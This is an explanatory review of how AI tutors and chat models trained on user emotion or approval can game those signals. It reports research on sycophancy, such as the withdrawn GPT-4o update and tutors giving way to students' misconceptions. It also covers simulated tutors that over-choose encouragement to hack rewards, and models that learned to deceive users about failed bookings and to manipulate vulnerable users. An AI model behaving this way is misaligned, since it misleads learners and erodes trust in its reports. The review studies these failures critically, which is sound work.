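The tutor that gave away nearly every solution produced the largest rise in success because the student could copy the answer from the conversation. It was rewarded for correct answers rather than emotion, but a tutor rewarded for a student's relief would have much the same incentive to give away solutions.

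In *ClinTutor-R1*, He, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a tutor for groups of medical students, using simulated students and patients, and tested rewards that were closer to emotional ones. In early experiments, rewards that emphasized friendliness or the sentiment of the dialogue could make the tutor too agreeable, a form of the sycophancy that language models also show outside teaching. The tutor sometimes softened or skipped its correction when a student made a dangerous medical inference. With rewards for reaching the right diagnosis, the tutor instead learned to reveal the diagnosis early.

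This observation is useful, but He and colleagues don't report how often either happened. They changed the reward before they tested the finished tutor with 200 real medical students, so nobody knows how real students would have responded to the agreeable version.

### Exploiting detector errors

Every detector makes mistakes, and optimization makes them matter more. If a tutor chose its remarks without looking at the score, the detector would overrate some and underrate others, and the errors would tend to cancel out. But training favors the remarks with the highest scores, and a remark can score high because it works or because the detector overrates it.

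A toy calculation shows how much of a top score can be error. Suppose a tutor has 20 possible remarks. Their true effects on students' feelings vary around an average of 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the detector's error for each remark varies independently by the same amount. If both are normally distributed, the highest-scoring remark will score about 2.6 on average, of which 1.3 is a real effect and 1.3 is error. With 1,000 remarks, the error in the top score rises to about 2.3. A language model can produce a practically unlimited number of remarks, so far more of the detector's errors can turn up in training.

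More data averages out random errors in detecting emotions, but not an error that recurs whenever the tutor takes a certain action. Since frustrated people often smile, a detector that treats smiles as pleasure would overrate some actions that frustrate students. Even after a million lessons, the tutor would still overrate those actions, and its estimates would have higher statistical confidence.

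A detector can also stop working because the lesson has changed. *Item Response Theory-Based Gaming Detection* applied an established detector of students' gaming to different versions of an algebra tutor. The detector had passed earlier validation, but here the gaming it detected was not associated with learning. Factors that varied between and within the versions seemed to contribute to this result. The detector looked for a behaviour, not an emotion, and no tutor had trained against it. Still, a tutor that learns from a detector keeps changing the lesson, which takes it further from the conditions in which the detector was validated.

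### Losing unhappy learners

An average can rise because the people who lowered it have gone. Suppose an app has 100 learners, of whom 60 have an average mood score of 0.6 and 40 have a score of −0.3. The overall average is

(60 × 0.6 + 40 × −0.3) / 100 = 0.24

If 30 of the unhappy learners give up, the average becomes

(60 × 0.6 + 10 × −0.3) / 70 = 0.47

The score has nearly doubled, although nobody feels any better. Skalse and colleagues mention a similar trick in education, in which universities rejected their best-qualified applicants to look more selective and improve their ratings.

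A tutor that learns from total reward instead of an average can have the same incentive, depending on where zero falls on the reward scale. If the reward is −0.3 at every step with an unhappy learner, ten more steps lower the total by 3, so the tutor does better if he leaves at once. If the scale runs from 0 to 100, as it did for the Spanish-teaching robot, even a miserable learner adds something to the total, so the tutor does better by keeping him. Adding 100 to every score can therefore reverse what the tutor learns to do with the students who like it least.

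Students do stop using tutors that fail them. *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (2026) collected cybersecurity students' reasons for no longer using an AI tutor. There were 151 mentions of it becoming less helpful on harder challenges and 83 of wrong or misleading information, but only 11 of no longer needing it. If the tutor had been scored on its users' average mood, these departures would probably have raised its score. The study doesn't show a tutor driving students away to raise its score.

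The average can also exclude students who are still in their seats. If a tutor's reward counts only the faces the camera detects, an action that makes annoyed students turn to their neighbours removes those students from the average.

### Changing what learners come to want

A tutor can also raise its future rewards by changing its students' preferences. Suppose the student with the bracket problem has spent a month with a tutor that supplies answers on request. She may have found hints mildly irritating at first, but now she finds them insulting, so the tutor gains more reward than before by giving her the answer instead of a hint. If the designers ask students what they prefer, the students will by then truthfully say that they dislike hints.

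A policy trained with a discount factor γ near 1, which gives later rewards almost as much weight as immediate ones, has more incentive to shape students' preferences than one trained only on the next reaction. It can earn more reward overall by causing some complaints now if students become easier to please later. A good teacher does something similar when she gets a class used to hard problems, so shaping preferences isn't bad in itself. But an emotion reward favours whichever habits produce the most pleasant expressions, and those may be the easier ones to teach.

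The direct evidence is about how learners respond to help. In Liu's trials, people who had used AI help gave up sooner once they lost it. *Data-Driven Hints in Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2026), a review, reports that hints giving the exact next step help more students finish, but can also encourage them to request hint after hint without thinking and may not teach them to solve problems alone. Neither source shows a tutor that learned to exploit these effects.

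### How much weight must learning have?

The obvious remedy is to reward learning as well as emotion. A toy example with invented figures shows how much weight learning might need.

| Action | Effect on detected affect | Effect on learning |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | 0.8 | 0 |
| Hard exercise | −0.2 | 1.0 |

Let w be the weight on learning and 1 − w the weight on affect. The rewards are then

- Praise: 0.8(1 − w)
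- Hard exercise: −0.2(1 − w) + w

The exercise scores higher than praise when w > 1 − w, or w > 0.5. With any smaller weight, the tutor praises every time, because mixing the two would not raise its score in this example.

Now suppose that praise also draws a polite smile, which adds 0.2 to the detected affect without any change in feeling. Praise then earns 1.0(1 − w), and the exercise wins only if w is greater than 1.2(1 − w), which means w must be above about 0.55. If a designer had cautiously set w at 0.52, the tutor would have chosen the exercise without the smile (0.42 against 0.38 for praise). The smile raises what praise earns to 0.48, so the tutor switches to praise.

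Errors in measuring learning have a similar effect. If only 70 per cent of the benefit of the exercise shows up in the reward, because the rest appears weeks later, the threshold is about 0.59 without the smile and about 0.63 with it. So no weight is safe in general, and before choosing one, a designer has to know roughly how wrong both measures are.

### A simulated tutor that chose encouragement

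In April 2026, Olukola and Rahimi (2026), in *Pedagogical Safety in Educational Reinforcement Learning*, studied this trade-off in a simulated course of 27 concepts in Python, a programming language. At each step the tutor chose one of eight actions, including encouragement, a hint, an explanation, an exercise and a hard challenge. They compared four tutors:

- one rewarded only for engagement
- one rewarded only for mastery, the simulated learner's knowledge
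- a mixed tutor, with weights of 0.3 on engagement, 0.5 on mastery and 0.2 on whether the action suited the learner
- a constrained tutor, with the mixed reward and two fixed rules

The fixed rules allowed the constrained tutor to teach only concepts whose prerequisites the learner had mastered, and required its actions to average at least 0.4 in mental demand over ten steps. Olukola and Rahimi rated demand from 0 for encouragement to 1 for a hard challenge. Each tutor taught ten 150-step sessions with each type of simulated learner (struggling, average and advanced), for a total of 120 sessions and 18,000 interactions across all tutors.

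| Tutor | Encouragement, share of actions | Average demand | Mastery gain across the three learner types | Severity index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement only | 25.8% | 0.281 | 0.011 to 0.013 | 0.645 |
| Mastery only | 1.9% | 0.393 | 0.014 to 0.021 | 0.105 |
| Mixed | 32.6% | 0.308 | 0.010 to 0.016 | 0.317 |
| Constrained | 12.2% | 0.433 | 0.013 to 0.022 | 0.102 |

A tutor that picked among the eight actions at random would choose encouragement 12.5 per cent of the time. The mixed tutor chose it in 32.6 per cent of interactions, although encouragement taught nothing and mastery had half the weight.

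Olukola and Rahimi suggest that encouragement gave a dependable reward when the gain from teaching was small or uncertain. Their scaling of the rewards probably mattered too. They multiplied changes in engagement by 3 and changes in mastery by 100. Encouragement could raise engagement by 0.8 and so earn 0.3 × 0.8 × 3 = 0.72, while a typical step in mastery of about 0.01 earned 0.5 × 0.01 × 100 = 0.5. This comparison leaves out the effects of other actions on engagement, but it shows that the nominal weight of 50 per cent did not make learning the larger part of the reward.

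The mixed tutor even used more encouragement than the tutor rewarded only for engagement, but I would not conclude much from that difference. The engagement-only tutor also often gave hints, which made up 26.8 per cent of its actions, and a few unusual sessions can move these averages. In a further run without the demand rule, one session consisted of 133 encouragements in 150 steps, enough to contribute about three percentage points to an average over 30 sessions.

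### What the severity index measures

The last column of the table is Olukola and Rahimi's Reward Hacking Severity Index, which is meant to be high when a tutor earns a lot of reward while breaking conditions for good teaching. It uses three rates of violation:

- v₁, the share of ten-step windows with too little progress in mastery
- v₂, the share of ten-step windows in which average demand falls below 0.4
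- v₃, the share of steps at which accumulated engagement reward exceeds 1.2 times accumulated mastery reward, after rescaling both

The index is

(tutor's reward / highest reward of any tutor) × √((v₁² + v₂² + v₃²) / 3)

The engagement-only tutor's violation rates were 0.538, 0.708 and 0.677, which combine to 0.645. It earned the highest reward, so its index is 1.000 × 0.645 = 0.645. The constrained tutor's rates were 0.214, 0.058 and 0.345, which combine to 0.237. It earned 43.3 per cent as much reward, so its index is 0.433 × 0.237, or about 0.10.

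A tutor can lower the index by earning less reward, even if it teaches no better. The mastery-only tutor has almost the same index as the constrained one, although it broke the demand condition in 39.1 per cent of windows, compared with 5.8 per cent for the constrained tutor. The constrained tutor also had to follow the demand rule while teaching, so its low violation rate is largely built in. The index is reasonable for comparing tutors within one simulation, but a value of 0.10 has no clear meaning for a school.

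### Testing the result

The main result depends on an assumption about encouragement. Olukola and Rahimi set its engagement gain higher than any other action's and its learning gain to exactly zero. With those values, a tutor rewarded enough for engagement will tend to choose encouragement, much as in the toy example. The study therefore shows what follows from the assumption, but not how often it holds. Olukola and Rahimi acknowledge this, calling the assumption a "worst-case abstraction" and noting that timely encouragement may keep a struggling student working.

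The assumption is probably wrong for some real learners, as the AutoTutor trial suggested for students with little prior knowledge. A tutor trained in a simulation where encouragement had a small, delayed benefit for struggling learners might use encouragement about as often as a good teacher does.

In the simulation, the mixed tutor's learners gained somewhat less mastery than the constrained tutor's, but the differences were not statistically significant for any type of learner. Olukola and Rahimi conclude that the mixed tutor failed more in how it behaved than in how much its learners learned. They argue that the harm could build up over longer periods, which is plausible, but 150 steps were too few to test it.

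A second simulation shows how a tutor's behaviour can depend on what its designers left out. In *PedagoReLearn* (Hallmark, 2026), a tutor chose between teaching, quizzing and reviewing. It gained one point for each correct quiz answer and 500 points when the learner had mastered everything, and it lost one point for each step. The simulated learner never forgot anything, so reviewing had no special value. With the trained tutor, the learner reached mastery in about 25 or 26 steps, compared with 37 for a fixed sequence. The trained tutor chose quizzes 36.1 to 38.6 per cent of the time.

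Hallmark treats this as a drift away from lasting learning. But the drift is small, since equal use would be 33.3 per cent, and recalling material from memory is one of the better ways to retain it. The more serious problem is that the tutor is trained on learners who never forget, so it cannot learn that review is useful.

*MC-CPO* (2026), in which the same researchers present a constrained training algorithm, uses real logs, which would be stronger evidence than either simulation if they showed tutors choosing actions to raise engagement. They don't, so the paper's percentages are not evidence of tutors gaming a signal. It reports the "reward hacking pattern" in 26.5 per cent of interactions from one learning platform and 3.1 per cent from another, counting every correct answer that did not lead the platform to register an improvement in mastery. Normal learning can include such answers.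 With the figures used earlier for the mastery estimate, one correct answer raises it from 50 to 82 per cent and a second to about 95. If the platform registers mastery only at 95, the first answer counts as reward hacking.

### Students who game the system

Researchers know far more about gaming by students than by tutors. Baker's *Gaming the System* traces the first report of it to 1973, when students received their lessons by teletype. A high-school student called it "sleazing". Because that word was too rude for journals, Baker held a contest for a better term, which the computer scientist Desney Tan won with "gaming the system".

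The term appeared in 2004 in *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom*, a study by Baker, Corbett and colleagues of 70 students aged about 12 to 14 using a maths tutor. Observers watched each student for 20 seconds at a time and made 563 observations. They saw gaming in 3 per cent of the observed time, but 24 per cent of the students did it at least once. Students who gamed more scored lower on the final test (correlation −0.38). Chatting about other things took up 11 per cent of the time, and its correlation with the score was weaker (−0.19) and not statistically significant.

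Students who game may know less to begin with, so the researchers compared the eight students who gamed most with 24 who never gamed but had started with similarly low scores. Those who gamed averaged 44 per cent on the final test, compared with 68 per cent for the others. With only eight students in one group, the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10), but it is large. According to *Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols* (2026), later studies have repeatedly linked gaming with poorer learning in both the short and the long term.

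*Why Students Engage in Gaming the System Behavior in Interactive Learning Environments* reports that 10 to 40 per cent of students game at least some of the time, depending on the system. Baker notes that when a teacher tells students to stop, they typically start again as soon as the teacher walks away.

A student who asks for the answer is not always avoiding the work. *From Answer Generators to Reasoning Facilitators* (2026) found that students under heavy time pressure resisted sequences of guiding questions that they could not skip. Some wanted the answer and an explanation first, so that they could decide where to spend their effort. This can be sensible for a student with four subjects to finish that evening. A tutor that treated every request for the answer as gaming would annoy students who were managing their time well.

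Students who game a tutor make its measures less reliable. *Measuring the Impact of Student Gaming Behaviors on Learner Modeling* (2025) simulated students who clicked through the hints and then entered the correct answer half a second later, a pattern that can lead software to overestimate what a student knows. Unless the tutor discounts answers that follow hints, a copied answer could raise its mastery estimate as much as one the student worked out. So if designers reward the tutor for estimated mastery instead of detected emotion, both the tutor and the student can still exploit the estimate.

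A tutor's help can both improve students' feelings and encourage gaming. In *Assessing the Impact and Underlying Pathways of Sequenced AI feedback* (2026), students who received layered feedback benefited through its effect on their emotions. But they also more often submitted three or more answers to the same task, which was associated with lower scores on the final test, and the two effects cancelled out. Total study time was about the same, so these students probably spent less time thinking about each piece of feedback. A reward based on emotion would have included the emotional benefit but not the lower scores associated with repeated submissions.

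### Acting frustrated

A student who knows that a tutor responds to frustration can also fake it. If the tutor switched to an easier equation whenever its camera detected a frown for twenty seconds, a class of 14-year-olds would soon work this out and tell each other. No study has documented students doing this in a real lesson. But people will perform for a camera when they know their expressions have an effect, as museum visitors did when they exaggerated theirs to train a game-playing program.

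The closest evidence in tutoring comes from simulated students. *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks* (2026) trained a language model to play a student who tries to extract answers from tutors. Three tutors revealed the answer to an ordinary simulated student in 4, 10 and 14 per cent of conversations, and to the trained one in 70, 34 and 82 per cent. The trained student had learned emotional manipulation along with other kinds of persuasion, so these figures don't show the effect of the emotional appeals alone. They also cover only typed messages, and a fake facial expression may be harder to keep up than a typed plea.

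Faking frustration would be a worse problem with a tutor that learns from emotion than with one that follows written rules. Designers can see that a written rule gives easier problems to students who frown, and they can change it. When a learning tutor tries an easier problem and the student stops frowning, the tutor is rewarded for relieving her frustration. The student gets less work, so she frowns again at the next hard problem. Each reinforces the other's behavior, and the log records what look like frustrated students recovering quickly after the tutor steps in.

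## Do language models trained on users' reactions learn to please them?

Language models trained on users' approval can learn to please people at the expense of accuracy. This seems to have happened to ChatGPT in 2025, and in simulations, models have learned to deceive users who reward deception. There is less evidence about tutors. Some recent models drop a correct explanation when a student objects, but the tests that showed this used scripted students and did not link the behaviour to any particular training signal.

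### How a thumbs-up becomes a reward

Developers usually train a language model first to predict text and then to give good answers. In the second stage they often use reinforcement learning, with a score for each reply as the reward. Any number can serve as the score, such as 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down. The score can also come from a sentiment program that rates the student's next message, giving 0.9 to "thanks, that's so clear!" and 0.1 to "this is stupid".

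Most users never click either button, so developers commonly train a second model on the votes they have to predict how people would rate other replies. The language model then learns to write replies with higher predicted ratings. The second model makes mistakes, as an affect detector does.

Students give a thumbs-up deliberately, unlike a smile caught on camera, so it is better evidence that they liked the reply. It is no better as evidence that they will remember how to multiply out a bracket next month. Companies still have good reasons to use this feedback, because it costs almost nothing to collect, reflects the satisfaction they want to sell, and can help a model adapt to individual users.

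### The update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, finished releasing an update to its GPT-4o model on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company had recognised the problem and changed the model's standing instructions. It began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

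The update combined several changes, including fresher data, a different use of ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. In its early assessment, OpenAI said the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also said that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable answers.

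Adding a new training signal can weaken an existing one, because only their relative weight matters. In an invented example, a student asks whether 3(x − 2) = 3x − 2 is right. A plain correction scores 1.0 for accuracy and 0.4 for approval, while warm praise with a vague hint scores 0.8 and 0.9. If accuracy has a weight of 0.8 and approval 0.2, the correction scores higher overall, by 0.88 to 0.82. If the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, the praise scores higher, by 0.83 to 0.82, even though the accuracy scores are unchanged.

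OpenAI's checks before the release did not stop it. The model did well on the standard tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version, and OpenAI released it because of that result. Such trials count votes and patterns of use, so OpenAI was judging the model partly by the kind of signal that had helped to train it. The study of the Spanish-teaching robot had the same weakness, because it used one face-reading program both to reward the robot and to measure the result.

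This is the most important case involving real users, but it comes from OpenAI's account of its own product, which contains no figures. OpenAI changed several things at once, and the account includes no comparison that would separate the effect of the votes from that of the other changes.

An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. That would probably help a tutor, because a student who fails an exam after weeks of praise will not stay satisfied. It would help less with someone who is learning for pleasure and never takes a test.

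### Learning which users to manipulate

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on user approval to study the effects. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and supplied the feedback. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model to write more replies like those with the most positive feedback and fewer like those with the most negative.

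| Simulated user | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|
| Wants support for a harmful habit, such as drug use | Encourage the habit |
| Wants to book a trip, but the booking tool fails | Say that the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Is unsure whether to do something harmful | Leave out the risks |
| Asks about a political subject | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

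Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, and it also appeared in larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family.

Few real users would reward all of this, so the researchers repeated the first case with a mixed population in which most users gave higher ratings to sound advice and as few as 2 per cent rewarded encouragement of their harmful habits. The model learned to tell the two groups apart by character traits implied in each user's background information, such as being easily persuaded. It gave sound advice to the majority and encouraged the harmful habits of the rest.

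The arithmetic makes this unsurprising. Suppose each user gives 1 point for the kind of reply they like and 0 for the other kind.

- Sound advice for everyone: 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0 = 0.98
- Encouragement for everyone: 0.98 × 0 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.02
- A different reply for each group: 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 1 = 1.00

Only the third policy earns the full reward. If a few students give a thumbs-up only when a tutor accepts their answers, one that adapts to individual students can likewise learn to agree with those students and correct everyone else. This would barely change the year group's average test score.

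Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding safety examples, up to three-quarters of the training data, reduced the harm only a little. Removing conversations that another model judged harmful worked better in some settings but backfired in the booking task. The model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead steered users away from booking at all, which is harder to detect. A tutoring system trained with a filter against false praise might similarly learn to change the subject whenever a student makes a mistake.

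Standard tests would not have caught the problem. The trained models often did no worse than the original on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity. When 2 per cent of users were open to manipulation, there was no difference. Adding safety examples to the training data improved some test scores, but the harmful behaviour continued.

The main weakness is that Williams and colleagues chose what the simulated users would reward. They describe one setting, in which users enjoy the harmful act and then rate the conversation more highly, as unrealistic. Training over longer conversations of up to ten steps was too unstable to show whether giving more weight to later rewards would lead to more manipulation. The study shows what training can do with exploitable feedback, but it doesn't measure how much of real users' feedback is exploitable. Williams and colleagues do cite some evidence from real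 people. In a study by Wen and others from about the same time, models trained on human ratings became better at convincing people that wrong answers were right.

### Warm replies and wrong answers

A model can become more agreeable even when nobody rewards it for pleasing users. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five models to imitate friendly replies. They had GPT-4o write warmer versions of the 3,667 replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations. Their instructions, given in the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), were to write with empathy, reassurance and the tone of a close friend while keeping every factual detail unchanged.

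The researchers then asked the original and warm models questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. On plain questions, the original models were wrong between 4 and 35 per cent of the time, depending on the task, and warm training raised the error rate by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The increases of 10 to 30 points given in the abstract are larger than this average. The gap between the original and warm models also depended on what else the user wrote.

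| The user's message | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Plain question | 7.4 |
| Question with admiration for or deference to the model | 5.2 |
| Question with a sad remark | 11.9 |
| Question with a false belief | 11.0 |
| Question with a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In the paper's example, a user who feels down says she thinks the Earth is flat. The original model explains that it is a sphere, while the warm model sympathizes and tells her she is right. A discouraged student who has just made a mistake might send a similar message, such as "I'm hopeless at this. Isn't it 3x − 2?" The study did not test tutoring. The warm models did about as well as the originals on an ordinary set of maths problems, but those problems did not include a student's wrong answer.

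Ibrahim and colleagues tested for other causes. The warm models wrote shorter replies, but allowing for length reduced the gap only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Three models trained on the same conversations in a cold, concise style made about as many errors as before, or fewer. Instructing a model to be warm also increased errors, though less consistently than training did.

These models learned by imitation, so the study is not evidence about the effects of reward. It does suggest that warmer models may also agree more with users, perhaps because people who write kindly often avoid contradicting each other. If so, rewarding friendly replies could produce a tutor that accepts wrong answers, even if its designers never reward agreement.

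### Can a model be both warm and accurate?

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that Ibrahim's conclusion is incomplete. They trained three models on a larger set of the same kind of conversations, but included a version with the original replies unchanged. This neutral training did as much damage as warm training, and often more. One model, Llama-3.1-8B, solved 39 per cent of a set of maths problems before training, 25 per cent after neutral training and 41 per cent after warm training. They think the losses occurred mainly because the training conversations were unlike the tests.

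They then built a smaller training set of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests more closely. In one version, every reply was warm. In the other, the tone depended on the task: direct for maths, firm where a user held a false belief, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. The losses were generally much smaller with this data. Llama also resisted sycophancy more often with the matched tone, but still in only 9.6 per cent of cases, up from 3.7 per cent.

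The reply is persuasive about the size of the effect, but Shi's own results suggest that warmth still matters. The table shows scores on a test of whether a model stays honest under pressure.

| Model | Before training | Warm for every task | Tone matched to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

All three models scored lower when trained to be constantly warm, and higher with the matched tone than with constant warmth. The test has only 125 questions, so the smaller differences could be due to chance, but the direction is the same each time. Shi and colleagues also used reinforcement learning with a reward centred on empathy. Empathy rose, while factual recall and honesty fell. This experiment is closer to rewarding a tutor for a student's feelings than any of the imitation experiments are.

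The practical lesson for a tutor is to be candid about the mathematics while staying warm toward the student, though this may be harder than it sounds. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in conversations of several turns. The models were often sycophantic but rarely cold when given ordinary instructions. An instruction to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight, but seven then failed more often to acknowledge a user who deserved it, and about half of these new failures were severe. In a smaller test of four models, an instruction that explicitly allowed warmth still had this side effect in two.

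Adding a sentence to the instructions can make a tutor flatter students less, but it may also make the tutor withhold credit from a student who has worked something out. Training on examples of both avoiding flattery and giving due credit, as Shi and colleagues did, looks more promising. None of these studies measured whether students learned more from a model that did both.

### Tutors that give way

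*Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) presents a test for this problem in teaching. A scripted student states a misconception, the tutor responds, and the student then presses the tutor to agree. The test scores only the tutor's second response. It covers 360 misconceptions from six subjects, including maths, physics and economics. Each misconception appears in nine versions, combining three levels of confidence with three kinds of pressure.

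In tests, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two models from late 2025, each gave in to pressure about 14 per cent of the time, but to different kinds of pressure.

| Pressure from the student | GPT-5.2 gave way | Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave way |
|---|---|---|
| Uses advanced terms that do not fit the lesson | 7.7% | 17.9% |
| Appeals to notes or a teacher | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Asks the tutor not to say she is wrong | 18.1% | 8.9% |

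In the last row, which is the closest to an emotional signal, GPT-5.2 gave way twice as often as Claude, and the student's confidence made little difference to either model. Both companies train their models in many unpublished ways, so the comparison can't show whether user approval contributed to the difference between them.

The 14 per cent depends heavily on who does the judging. GPT-5.2 and Claude each judged every response. GPT-5.2 found no cases in which it had given way itself, while Claude found that GPT-5.2 had done so 14.1 per cent of the time. Kasneci and Kasneci settled the disagreements themselves, judging 520 of the 530 disputed responses to be sycophantic. They also rechecked 98 responses on which the two models had agreed, and changed 10 of them to sycophantic. If that sample is typical, the true rate is nearer 23 per cent. But Kasneci and Kasneci were also arguing that the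 problem is serious, and independent teachers might have been more lenient with a tactful answer.

This matters for training as well as testing, because developers often use one language model to score another. If GPT-5.2 had supplied the reward for a tutor based on GPT-5.2, giving way would not have lowered the tutor's reward.

Kasneci and Kasneci accept two objections. A blunt correction can discourage a student from continuing, so a softer reply may be good teaching, and a tutor may be right to follow the class teacher's notation. They therefore count a response as a failure only if it endorses or substantially blurs the misconception after the student has asked for agreement. "You're close, and lots of people write that, but the 3 multiplies the 2 as well" would pass.

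They did not measure learning and do not claim that these failures harm it. *Why AI Tutors Need Corrective Courage* (2026), a summary from TUM, where both work, advises schools to check, before using a tutor in class, that it can stay supportive without abandoning a correction.

### What happens over a longer conversation

Students usually talk to a tutor for more than two turns. *SAFETUTORS* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models in maths, physics and chemistry, using both single questions and conversations of five to eight turns. It looked for eleven kinds of harm, such as giving away answers or discouraging students from checking their own work.

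The paper's most striking result is that "pedagogical" harm rose from 17.7 per cent of single replies to 77.8 per cent of longer conversations. This category covers only students who trust the tutor too much, depend on it or become emotionally attached to it. In physics, the rate for GPT-5-mini rose from 9 to 93 per cent.

Part of this rise comes from the design of the test. The researchers wrote the longer conversations to push the tutor step by step towards a particular harm, rather than simply continuing the single questions. They used a method that security testers use to break a model's safeguards. Dependence and attachment also have little room to appear in one reply. Averaged over all eleven kinds of harm, the increase was only 6 to 11 percentage points. The rate of false or misleading information fell from 61 to 12 per cent, so the tutors could be factually reliable while encouraging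 students to depend on them.

The study also used a language model to rate how each longer conversation had affected the student. In maths, the scores for improved motivation ranged from 21.5 to 27.8 per cent across the tutors, while the highest score for learning in any subject was about 13 per cent. One would expect this pattern from tutors that please students more than they teach them. But the scores are one model's ratings of scripted students, and the study did not test what the students knew.

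### A veto for a friendly medical tutor

He and colleagues found that their medical tutor, ClinTutor-R1, became too agreeable when early training rewards emphasized friendliness or pleasant dialogue. In response, they stopped a high score for manner from making up for a dangerous answer.

The final reward adds up scores for the form of the reply, the tutor's analysis of each student, and clinical accuracy and safety. If a reply contains a medical error, leaves unsafe reasoning uncorrected or breaks the required format, its total becomes −15, whatever its other scores. For example, three replies might score 4, 5 and 6 before this penalty, and the friendliest, which scores 6, might let a dangerous suggestion pass. The penalty makes that reply the worst of the three, so training no longer favours it.

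Early in training, 8 to 12 per cent of replies triggered the veto, and later fewer than 2 per cent did. The researchers also trained a version without the veto, which scored 6.92 out of 10 for safety on one set of cases, compared with 8.26 for the version with it. The scores for teaching strategy were almost the same (8.30 without the veto and 8.33 with it), so a designer who looked only at those would have seen no reason to keep the veto.

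He and colleagues then simulated a group of four students and planted a mistake in one of them. In 88.5 per cent of cases, that student admitted the mistake and corrected it straight after the tutor's guidance. This is encouraging, but a simulated student may concede more readily than a real medical trainee. The 200 real students who tried the tutor only rated it, and although their ratings were high, approval is the kind of evidence that had misled the early versions.

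The veto is also only as reliable as the model that applies it. GPT-5.2 detected none of its own lapses in the Kasneci test, which is a reason for caution, although a dangerous drug dose is probably easier to detect than a reply that tactfully backs down.

### Students whose feelings come from a formula

Training by trial and error takes many thousands of conversations, and it would be wrong to try out bad teaching on that many children. Researchers therefore use simulated students, and some of these have simulated feelings. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning based AI tutor for Socratic Interdisciplinary Instruction*, describe one in detail. Their student has a mastery level m between 0 and 1 for each concept, a learning rate α, and a range w of difficulty that she can cope with. If the tutor's explanation has difficulty d, her new mastery is

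m + α(1 − m) if d lies between m and m + w

and otherwise her mastery does not rise. Her frustration goes up when a question is harder than m + w, and her boredom goes up as m approaches 1. A language model writes her replies to match these numbers. Part of the tutor's reward depends on her gains in mastery, and another part on the quality of its teaching, including emotional support intended to keep her absorbed in the task. The tutor loses reward for giving answers away.

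A student with mastery m = 0.4, α = 0.5 and w = 0.2 reaches a mastery of 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7 after any explanation with a difficulty between 0.4 and 0.6. An explanation with a difficulty of 0.65 teaches her nothing and frustrates her. Because the gain is the same throughout the range, the tutor has no reason to choose a demanding question near the top, where slightly misjudging the difficulty would lose the whole gain.

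A tutor can learn these rules well and still misjudge real students. In the productive-failure studies, students often learned more when they first attempted a problem that was too hard for them, provided an explanation followed. In this simulation, students never learn from a problem beyond the range, so the tutor can't discover that method. The boredom rule is also doubtful. San Pedro and colleagues found more boredom on material that students probably did not know, whereas in the formula students get bored by what they have mastered. A tutor trained on the formula would tend to offer harder material to a student who had already given up.

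The formula also makes a frustrated simulated student more likely to ask a question, especially if she is curious and lacks confidence. Some real students do ask when frustrated, but others go quiet, guess or close the laptop. A tutor trained only on students who ask questions isn't trained to respond to the others.

Jiang and colleagues tested whether their simulated student seemed real. Four education experts saw 100 sets of three replies, one from a real pupil and two from different simulators, and picked the most authentic. They chose the real pupil 42.1 per cent of the time and the new simulator 41.7 per cent. This is good evidence that the simulated student writes like a pupil, but an expert can't tell from a single reply whether its frustration rises and falls for the same reasons as a pupil's. The simulated student also improves on the learner in *PedagoReLearn* by forgetting what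 it doesn't practise. But all the learning gains the paper reports were made by simulated students.

Other researchers let a language model decide how the simulated person feels. In RLVER, a 2025 method for training empathetic chatbots, a simulated user produces an emotion score during the conversation, and that score is the reward. This avoids a crude formula and lets the model playing the user take account of what the chatbot wrote. But the chatbot learns what that particular simulated user responds to. If the simulated user's score rises whenever a reply begins "that sounds really hard", training will favour the phrase, even if a real student finds it unbearable after hearing it repeatedly.

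A trial with real people can reveal this kind of error, but testing the trained model with the same simulated user can't. A second simulator may have the same error, since many language models learned from similar text. In a trial of the Dutch tutor with real people, the router lost the advantage it had shown with simulated students.

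## Which designs make gaming less likely?

Designers can make gaming less likely by changing the reward, limiting the tutor's actions, or checking the results with measures not used in training. Each approach blocks some ways of gaming the signal and leaves others open. Researchers have tested the newest designs almost entirely on simulated learners, so schools still have the most reason to trust the slowest remedy, a delayed test with a comparison group.

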